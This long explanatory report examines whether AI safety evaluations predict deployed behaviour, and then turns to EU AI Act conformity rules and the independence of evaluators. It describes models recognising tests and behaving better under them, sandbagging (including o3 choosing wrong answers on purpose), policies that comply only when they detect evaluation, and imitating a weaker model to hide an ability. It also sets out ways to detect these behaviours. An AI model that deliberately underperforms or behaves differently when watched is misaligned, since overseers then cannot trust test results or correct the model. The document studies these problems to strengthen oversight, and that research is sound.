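The auditor first copies the claim word for word, then makes it measurable by specifying the behaviour, the grading rule, any limit, the version of the model and the intended use. The pharmacy's "our assistant is safe" might become "pharmacists would find dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 100 customer conversations". The limit must be set before the results are known, so that nobody can choose one to suit them. Many published claims would need this work. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 AI developers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from what the developers had released. The others often had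 ambiguous wording or an incomplete description of the test.

Next, the auditor builds the test-like and ordinary conditions and asks people to sort unlabelled samples from both. If they succeed, the auditor lists the features that let them tell the samples apart. A language model also sorts the samples as a further check. If customers use the product in very different ways, the auditor builds several versions of the ordinary condition. If the auditor cannot build any defensible version, the verdict is undetermined.

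Successful sorting proves that the two sets differ, but not that the ordinary set resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) checked the resemblance with an evaluation detector. The detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from every type of traditional test of GPT-5.2 as evaluations, but only 5.38% of conversations with real users. For simulated deployment, the rate was at most 2.6 times the rate for real users, or about 14%. One way to simulate deployment, which OpenAI describes, is to take real conversations, remove identifying details and have the new model continue from the same point.

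A model can suspect that it is being tested because of the task or because of the environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the two by using records of real coding work that AISI's staff did with Claude. If a suspicious-looking task is equally common in tests and in use, it should arouse suspicion about as often in both and distort the test little. An artificial environment is a bigger problem because it occurs only in the test.

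The auditor then gathers evidence that the system recognises tests, such as remarks in its reasoning or, with the developer's help, signs in its activations. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, Reflection's model Beam mentions being tested about as often in most of the company's safety tests as in ordinary use, except in a jailbreak test. But counting remarks misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat all evidence of recognition as secondary to behaviour, because safety claims are about what a system does, and an outside auditor can measure that without seeing inside the system.

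In the replay, the auditor runs the same tasks on the same version of the model under ordinary conditions and estimates the ED, with a margin of error. The auditor then removes the suspected cues one at a time. In the pharmacy's test, these might be perfect spelling and a tidy first line with the customer's details. The auditor counts a cue as important only if removing it changes the ED enough to affect the claim. This procedure can miss cues that have overlapping effects. If either perfect spelling or the tidy first line is enough to make the assistant more careful, removing just one will change nothing, and the auditor may wrongly dismiss both.

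Finally, the auditor writes a report that puts the original claim next to the restricted one and explains the difference. With the invented figures above, the pharmacy's restricted claim would be that pharmacists found no dangerous advice in 1,000 test-style conversations but found it in 25 when the same questions looked like customers' messages. Few companies would want to publish that claim, but it would at least make the weakness visible. Redwood Research argues that developers' current reports present alignment assessments as more reliable than they are.

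### The verdict on OpenAI and Apollo's training

Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to the training that OpenAI and Apollo used to reduce covert misconduct. After training, models took fewer covert actions in tests, but they also reasoned more about being tested. The safety claim they audit is that deployed models now take covert actions at a rate below some limit.

Covert actions became more common when OpenAI and Apollo removed remarks about tests from the model's reasoning. These experiments are a partial replay of the standard test without those remarks. If ordinary use contains few cues that prompt such remarks, the rate of covert actions in use is probably closer to the higher figure than to the standard test's.

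Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore limit the claim to the reported test conditions, under which the training reduced covert actions. At least part of that reduction depended on awareness of being tested, so the result does not establish a lasting reduction in use. They call this a risk of inversion but do not say the claim is inverted. The published report gives no limit for checking the rate, and nobody had replayed the tasks under realistic conditions. An edited test may also differ from ordinary use in many other ways.

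Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness on two coding tests but had not measured whether the model behaved differently on matched tasks in ordinary use, so the claim about its coding ability in use is undetermined. A claim that the model rarely takes destructive actions might be inverted, but the auditor would also need a replay to establish that.

### Limits of the method

Vishwarupe and colleagues relied on what companies had chosen to publish and made no new measurements. They call a real audit with a leading developer the most urgent next step. Until someone does one, nobody knows how often the method would overturn a safety claim or what it would cost. The cost could be high for rare failures, because supporting a strict limit on the failure rate takes as many clean replays as clean tests, and pharmacists would have to grade every replay.

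If the pharmacy can replay every task convincingly, it can answer its question about customers from the rate in the replays alone, without subtracting that rate from the test rate to get the ED. The ED is more useful when the pharmacy can replay only some of its tasks. An ED close to zero on a random sample of them would be a reason to trust the rest of the test.

The overall ED is also an average, so it can hide differences between subjects. An assistant might be more careful in tests than outside them when customers ask about overdoses, but less careful in tests when they ask about children's doses. These effects could cancel out, so the assessor would have to report the ED for each subject to reveal them.

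A convincing copy of ordinary use may be impossible to build. Some tasks exist only as tests, such as a staged scenario in which a model learns that its developer plans to delete it. Even copies of real work can have flaws. When OpenAI tests a model that works with tools, it has another language model imitate the tools' responses, and it warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial. A test environment that seemed realistic to earlier models may also look fake to newer ones.

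Human raters who sort samples may miss these flaws, because a model may be able to tell two sets of conversations apart by a pattern the raters never notice. The model would then recognise the replay as another test, and the measured ED could be near zero even though the true difference is large.

Developers can also train against a published method. They could make a model ignore the known cues while it still responds to others, or train it to stop mentioning tests without changing how it behaves in them. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest keeping some cues secret and changing the methods regularly, though they accept that this would only reduce the problem. These measures make an audit harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check.

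The result also depends on who decides what counts as ordinary use. If the pharmacy's supplier decides alone, it could lightly reword the test questions, call them realistic, find no difference and report an ED of zero. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want independent auditors, or the organisations that use the product, to be able to challenge the definition.

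## Can testing show that a system lacks a dangerous ability or disposition?

A replay under realistic conditions can estimate how often a system misbehaves, but some approvals depend on the stronger claim that the system could not do a certain kind of harm at all. The pharmacy might want to claim that its assistant cannot explain how to take a fatal overdose, or that it has no tendency to do so when nobody is checking. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers widely use tests of dangerous abilities to decide when parts of their safety plans apply. If a model hides an ability in such a test, its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

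### What a low score can mean

A model that succeeds on a test of a dangerous ability has that ability, but a model that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may not have brought the ability out, or the model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose the pharmacy's supplier gives the assistant 100 questions about lethal drug combinations, each with four possible answers, and it gets 27 right. Guessing would get about 25 right, but the assistant may still know the answers. It may have lost marks by refusing some questions or ignoring the required format, or it may have chosen wrong answers on purpose, as OpenAI's o3 did in the chemistry test with the hidden note. A score of 10 would be suspicious, because guessing would produce a score that low in fewer than 1 test in 1,000, and a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so often.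 But a model could hide its knowledge better by aiming for about 25.

Researchers treat a test score as a lower bound on ability. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran quotes Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 conclusion that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what AI systems can do, but not upper bounds.

### How far elicitation goes

Testers try to rule out poor elicitation by giving the model as much help as they can. They rewrite the prompt, add worked examples, supply tools or fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples). If the model still fails, there is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably these methods bring out abilities that models do have.

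Researchers measure this with password-locked models, which they have trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure the model's full ability with the password, then see how much of it each method recovers without the password. Mahran summarises two such studies. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on a model locked by a different method, circuit breaking. A low score after prompting alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of inability.

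AISI ran an exercise in which a team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues report that the team classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score, whatever caused the rise.

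Fine-tuning needs a correct demonstration, and nobody can write one for an attack that no expert has worked out. In AISI's exercise, demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not help. Outside testers may also lack the access needed to train the model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a lock installed by researchers may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals.

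Training can't settle claims about dispositions in the same way. If a developer trains the assistant to give out overdose instructions and it does so, the developer still doesn't know whether it would have given them out without that training.

### Policies that behave alike under test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains formally why a clean test cannot identify a disposition. The argument concerns policies, which are complete rules for a system's behaviour that give the probability of every possible response in every possible conversation.

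1. A test covers a finite set of conversations.
2. A policy can react to signs of being tested, such as a standard safety instruction at the start, as well as to the conversation itself.
3. Take two policies that respond identically throughout the test and differently elsewhere. One never gives overdose instructions, and the other withholds them only when it sees signs of a test.
4. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's responses. These are the same for both policies, so every possible transcript is equally likely under both.
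5. No way of scoring the transcripts can therefore do better than guessing which policy produced them.

A clean result shows only that the system follows one of the policies that behave the same way under test. More test conversations of the same kind do not narrow the possibilities.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, only half the layouts have them. A robust agent always takes the safe path, while a conditional agent takes it only when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise tries a shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional agent 0.008%. In use, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the conditional agent 48.4%, so the conditional agent must have ended up in the lava on nearly every run without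 guardrails.

A tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would have found the problem at once. The theorem applies to a fixed test, and a more varied test rules out more policies, though never all the bad ones. The theorem also doesn't show that bad policies are likely. The third step of the proof assumes that two such policies exist, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. We don't yet know whether real training produces them.

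Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to show that a model can easily learn to behave differently when it sees signs of testing, even though training might be expected to favour simpler rules that ignore them. The model learned to print a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. When given the exact instructions used in training, it chose the right label for every new request.

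But when the instructions had the same meaning in different words, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It produced a valid label in a third of the cases, and all but one of those labels were "refuse", whether the instructions described a test or real use. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can follow such a policy if someone trains it to, but not that ordinary training would produce one or that the policy would work outside the conditions it was trained on.

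Santos-Grueiro also derives a result that helps testers. A system can react only to differences it can observe, so the harder it is for the system to distinguish testing from use, the less its behaviour can change between them. The paper expresses this through mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, but a guessing example is simpler. Suppose an ideal guesser saw everything the assistant can observe in an equal mix of test and customer conversations, and correctly identified 55% of them. The rate of any behaviour could then differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two kinds of conversation.

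This guarantee is too weak for rare failures. It keeps the difference below 0.1 percentage points only if the ideal guesser is right at most 50.05% of the time. The pharmacy would need about 4 million conversations to measure even one real guesser's accuracy that precisely, and a better guesser might still exist.

### Imitating a weaker model

Mahran derives a similar limit for abilities from what the evaluator can tell apart. The theory covers any agent, whether a model, a person or an automated grader. It assumes that an agent's response to an input depends only on what the agent perceives of it, so the agent must respond in the same way to two inputs that look the same to it.

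If a system can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, it can work out how each input looks to the evaluator and respond as if it saw no more than that. A system that can't tell apart two inputs that need different responses will give both the same response and get at least one wrong. Passing a thorough enough test therefore shows that a system can make at least the distinctions the test requires, but doesn't show that it can make no finer ones.

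In Mahran's example, a judge shows an examinee worked solutions to a problem. Each solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The examinee passes on a solution if it sends back one that looks the same to the judge. The table shows how many of the 20 each examinee passes on, assuming that examinees that ignore or hide the reasoning always send back valid reasoning.

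| Examinee | Judge reads only the final answer | Judge also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and responds to all of it | 20 | 20 |
| Reads everything but hides that it reads the reasoning | 20 | 10 |
| Reads only the final answer | 20 | 10 |
| Reads only the final answer and mistakes 8 for 3 | 18 | 9 |

A judge who reads only final answers cannot distinguish the first three examinees. A judge who also reads the reasoning can identify the first as more perceptive, but still cannot tell the second, which is hiding an ability, from the third, which lacks it. A judge who treated every failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly accuse the third and fourth examinees. The less perceptive judge would not suspect the examinee that is actually hiding something.

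The same applies to a test of dangerous knowledge. A model that can make every distinction a weaker model makes could copy the weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. If it copies them exactly for every possible question, an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot distinguish the two models, however expert the evaluator or difficult the questions. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating with the test.

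### How well could a real model hide?

The strongest part of this result requires exact imitation. To pass for a weaker model, a model would have to predict how the weaker one answers every question in the test. Mahran proves that a suitable set of answers exists, but does not prove that a model could work it out. In earlier research, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to match a weaker model's abilities, but the match was only approximate.

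The model also has to know something about its evaluator. If the evaluator knows which mistakes honest weak models make, a sandbagger that makes different ones may attract attention. Mahran describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models were told to sandbag while a monitor, also a language model, read their reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2% to 6% of the attempts that lowered the score when the models did not know about it, and 16% to 36% when they did. Most models were also less successful at lowering their scores when they tried to be covert.

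The assumption that responses depend only on what the agent perceives excludes systems that remember earlier test questions, but Mahran can handle random variation in answers by treating the random number behind each answer as part of the input. If the tester can't control that number, an examinee that confuses two inputs has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on both by luck. Asking about each input three times lowers that maximum to 1 in 64.

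The theory is also less informative about language models because it counts copying as perception. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word therefore counts as telling all prompts apart. The floor that a pass establishes is then almost trivial, because the model may distinguish two questions perfectly and still be unable to answer either. The argument about imitating a weaker model doesn't have this problem.

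Optimists about testing can also point to methods that change the model instead of only questioning it. Tice and colleagues, whose work Mahran discusses, add random noise to a model's learned numbers. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can improve the scores of a model that is deliberately underperforming if it disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. When models were told to underperform, adding noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark.

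In a test closer to spontaneous sandbagging, Mistral Large was told to do its best but found a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. Its score on 30 mathematics problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two of the runs with noise. The test covered only one model and a few problems, and Tice and colleagues warn that the effect may be weaker on harder tasks. A tester who finds no improvement therefore can't rule out sandbagging.

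*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to recover hidden abilities without retraining the model. The researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations that differs between honest and sandbagging runs, then set it to the strength it has in an honest run. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores. If a model scores 30% when it sandbags and 80% when it doesn't, recovering 94% of the gap would raise its score to 77%.

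A pattern the researchers found using school science questions also brought out withheld knowledge of hazardous subjects, so a tester may not need to have the correct answers to dangerous questions. But the pattern depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, so a tester who doesn't know the cause may look for the wrong pattern. The method also needs an honest run for comparison, which is easy to get with the password but may be hard to get from an unfamiliar model.

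Probes have a similar weakness. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites research in which probes varied in performance between models and generalised poorly from one kind of deception to another.

These results suggest that current models are poor at hiding abilities from a tester who can train them or change their activations. They support the view that a model probably lacks an ability it never shows, especially if it has been trained on the task. However, almost all the evidence comes from models that hid abilities because researchers told or trained them to.

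### Google DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not able to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by a team of six from outside the company, which took about four person-months.

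According to the review, DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm while people oversee it. One is situational awareness, which is the model's ability to know facts about itself and its deployment, use them to reach a goal and seek more of them. The other is the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

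Barrett and colleagues reviewed 11 tests of situational awareness and found that nine all measured whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. They therefore counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also each ran in a single session, so they could miss awareness that builds up over several sessions or through stored memory.

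None of DeepMind's 11 tests could distinguish a model that lacked situational awareness from one that had it but did not act on it. A model could also fail them because it gave up too early or used its tools badly. DeepMind had not used training or internal evidence to look for hidden awareness.

The evidence on stealth was mixed. Barrett and colleagues thought two of the five tests meaningfully supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth. These tests required the model to cover its tracks and to get forbidden content past a filter. Two others gave weak evidence against the claim. In one of those, models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, though the reviewers thought this measured persuasion more than stealth.

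Overall, the reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not reliably show these behaviours during testing, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

They also questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, although nobody had hidden anything. Because the crash was an accident, it is weak evidence of how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. But it is relevant to DeepMind's main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm even if its aims were wrong, because that claim covers more than harm from scheming.

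DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses in its paper, including possible sandbagging, poor elicitation and a small, noisy set of human results for comparison, but it still expected the case to hold in the near future. The company clarified its headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft of it. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it only as research.

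A failed test of situational awareness is ambiguous, because a model needs some awareness of its situation to sandbag strategically. The model may lack that awareness or have enough of it to fail deliberately. These tests may still give early warning. If awareness develops gradually, some model should be aware enough to pass before any model is skilled enough to hide its awareness.

That defence works only if the developer tests often enough to catch a model at the intermediate stage. DeepMind intended its case to cover immediate successors for up to four months. Barrett and colleagues object that the case gave no evidence that the tests could still detect a capable schemer, and no way to tell when they no longer could. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve planning and situational awareness, because both make a model more useful to customers.

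## What do current AI rules and certificates take a pass to mean?

DeepMind voluntarily published its safety case. Governments are beginning to require evidence about AI systems, but they mostly require makers to run and document tests, without saying how good the results must be. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law of this kind, sets no maximum failure rate for any product.

### What the AI Act requires of a test

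Most of the Act's testing duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is generally high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party approval under one of these laws.

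The pharmacy's assistant could be high-risk or not depending on its intended purpose, even if it ran on the same model and made the same mistakes. European law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An assistant meant to work out doses for individual customers would probably count and need third-party approval, which would make it high-risk. If the pharmacy says that the assistant only repeats general information from package leaflets, it may be on neither list. The Act would then require little more than telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

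For a high-risk system, the European Commission's online text of *Article 9* requires the maker to test before launch, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The maker chooses the thresholds but must do so before seeing the results. Under *Article 15*, the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state how accurate it is. Neither article gives a number, so one pharmacy might set a limit of 1 dangerous conversation in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and both could comply if they could justify their choice.

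Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no single limit would suit both a CV filter and an insulin pump. Article 9's wording that testing "shall ensure" consistent performance is harder to defend. A test can measure a system's consistency within a margin of error, but making the system consistent takes design and repair.

### Who checks the maker's tests

*Article 43* determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For biometric systems, this depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to support a law. The start dates in the table come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026.

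| System | Example | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | Emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the maker has fully applied harmonised standards and prefers to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, other uses | Ranking job applicants | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | Dosing software that counts as a medical device | Whoever the product law specifies | 2 August 2028 |

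Annex VI of the Act describes self-assessment. The maker checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The documentation includes the test results, but nobody outside the company has to see them before launch.

A notified body is a certifier that a national authority has designated for this work. Under Annex VII, it reviews the maker's quality system and documentation and can ask for more evidence or tests. If the maker's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model's parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable checks. So even with a notified body, much of the behavioural evidence will probably come from tests the maker designed and ran.

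The resulting certificate can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products, which is a long time for a language model. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as under the FDA's change plans. Replacing the model behind the pharmacy's assistant probably would count. Gradual change is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk AI agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

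Until harmonised standards are available, makers of biometric systems can't apply them and so need a notified body. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) carried out a complete self-certification of an emotion-recognition system, using a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They could not have taken this route if the Act's duties had already applied.

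### Late standards and later dates

Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. If European AI law ever sets a failure limit or makes a test method compulsory, it may well do so through these standards.

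According to Nannini and colleagues, only one of the main standards, on quality management systems (how a company organises itself), had completed public consultation by early 2026. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness were still confidential drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the consultation stage.

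This delay was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, dates the Omnibus to 24 July. Until then, the duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. Systems already on the market at the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type. A maker could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without a conformity assessment. The maker might also hesitate to make large repairs, since a significant change ends the exemption.

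One new rule concerns behaviour directly and starts much earlier, on 2 December 2026. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" such output where it is foreseeable and reproducible. A regulator who repeatedly gets a forbidden image from a system has shown that the output is reproducible, but not that the safeguards were unreasonable. The law sets no rate that counts as reliable, so a maker that wants to defend itself with clean tests has no target. The explanatory part of the Omnibus accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

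### Sandbagging in the Code of Practice

The model behind the pharmacy's assistant probably comes from another company, which has separate duties. Under the Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how they can do this.

The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing an ability and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The methods it mentions include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing time for each answer. Testers should also match the effort that realistic attackers could make. A developer that only gave its model a list of questions would not meet this standard.

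But the Code doesn't specify how much sandbagging a method must detect. The experiments with password-locked models showed that a method that brings out one hidden ability may fail on another, so a signatory could follow the state of the art and still miss a dangerous ability.

Signatories also commit to using independent external evaluators, except when a model is no riskier than one already assessed or when they can't find anyone qualified. The European technology think tank interface had called for outside assessment by default, with exemptions only after a four-week search. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says the Code requires independent assessment in some situations, while NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it as a recommendation in EU law. They probably differ because the commitment binds only developers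 who sign.

The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus states that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A developer can use the Code to show that it complies, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that it does.

### The White House accord and the state laws

No US federal law requires developers to test a model before release. Instead, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. An auditor could examine a company's practices without testing any of its models.

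Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California's governor signed two laws about AI evaluators in September 2026. SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. The state had not yet settled what evaluators' work must include. A group of experts was due to recommend in November whether developers must have evaluators embedded in the company, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

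Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Australia is considering a duty to evaluate AI systems, and nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

### What existing certificates cover

The pharmacy can get a certificate without waiting for any of these laws, because certifiers already offer one for ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers, for example, who is responsible for a system and how the company reviews risks. Autischer and colleagues point out that it is not a technical specification for individual systems, and that a certificate doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act. Like an ISO 9001 certificate, it would not show how often the assistant gives dangerous advice.

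Checks on procedure are also a large part of compliance with the AI Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into individual checks and classes each as a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which examines behaviour. All seven checks on human oversight are controls. Five of the seven checks on robustness and safety are tests, but several of those, as worded, only establish that testing took place. For red-teaming, the assessor examines whether anyone conducts adversarial testing to uncover vulnerabilities, so a product could pass even if that testing found serious ones.

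Autischer and colleagues' exercise shows why the results matter too. The original system's data lacked the information on race and age that they needed to assess fairness. Technical testing then revealed further problems, including uneven performance, that a review of documents could have missed. The team improved the system until it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but had no time for the other four areas, which include safety and security. The same team rebuilt, improved and assessed the system, so no one independent checked the result.

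Graded benchmarks do measure behaviour. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts about 12,000 undisclosed prompts to a chatbot. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including self-harm and specialised advice on subjects such as health. Automated graders identify the unacceptable answers, and the chatbot gets one of five grades. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers, and the other four depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system.

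Unlike the AI Act, AILuminate has a numerical limit. A system could give 11 unacceptable answers out of 12,000 and still get the top grade, although its true rate of unacceptable answers on such prompts could be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The prompts are single messages and most have nothing to do with medicines, so an assistant that sometimes mixes up two blood thinners could still do very well.

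### Who pays the evaluator?

Evaluators usually work under contract to the company whose product they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

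Under the AI Act, the maker normally chooses any qualified notified body and pays it. The Omnibus creates an exception for some high-risk systems that need third-party assessment and are built on the maker's own general-purpose model. For these, the Commission chooses the notified body, but the maker still pays it directly. If Siegel-Singh's comparison is right, the maker's choice was a large part of the problem, so this may be a real improvement. The exception will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones, because it excludes products under Annex I.

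Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who helped review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that such links are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will have come into contact with the companies during their careers. Some groups are less dependent. A member of Redwood Research writes in an online discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be unfortunate for Redwood but would not threaten its existence.

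Companies also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often takes at least 20 business days. A report from a reduced evaluation can be accurate about everything that was tested and still leave out most of what needed testing.

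Anthropic plans to address the problem of access by embedding evaluators in the company with access similar to that of employees, starting with staff from the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warns of a different danger, that embedded auditors will make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. But he also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that is much easier to get from inside the company.

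### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting embedded evaluators publish their findings. The company could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, since nobody should publish a working recipe for a biological weapon. But "proprietary" is much broader than "security-sensitive", and a company could use it to withhold the details that outsiders need to judge a test.

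Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators working without a contract, and that company policies often discouraged such work. They recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. In 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff. The letter also recommends that companies admit several evaluation groups, which would make it harder for a company to rely on the most lenient one.

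By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says developers may use third-party assessment where appropriate, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Its member companies would thus decide when outsiders assess their systems and in how much depth.

### Should the law require tests now?

Many evaluators doubt that their results can support a binding verdict. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about behaviour outside a test's specific setting from that test. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes a speaker as saying that external auditors without the company's testing infrastructure can at best do red-teaming or test small components separately. They then have to judge whether the whole is probably safe, the speaker says. Fathom campaigns for independent verification bodies.

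Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, reported in August 2026 that frontier models gave somewhat different answers to the same task depending on who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work for an AI company. An embedded evaluator who tests the pharmacy's assistant from the developer's offices might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

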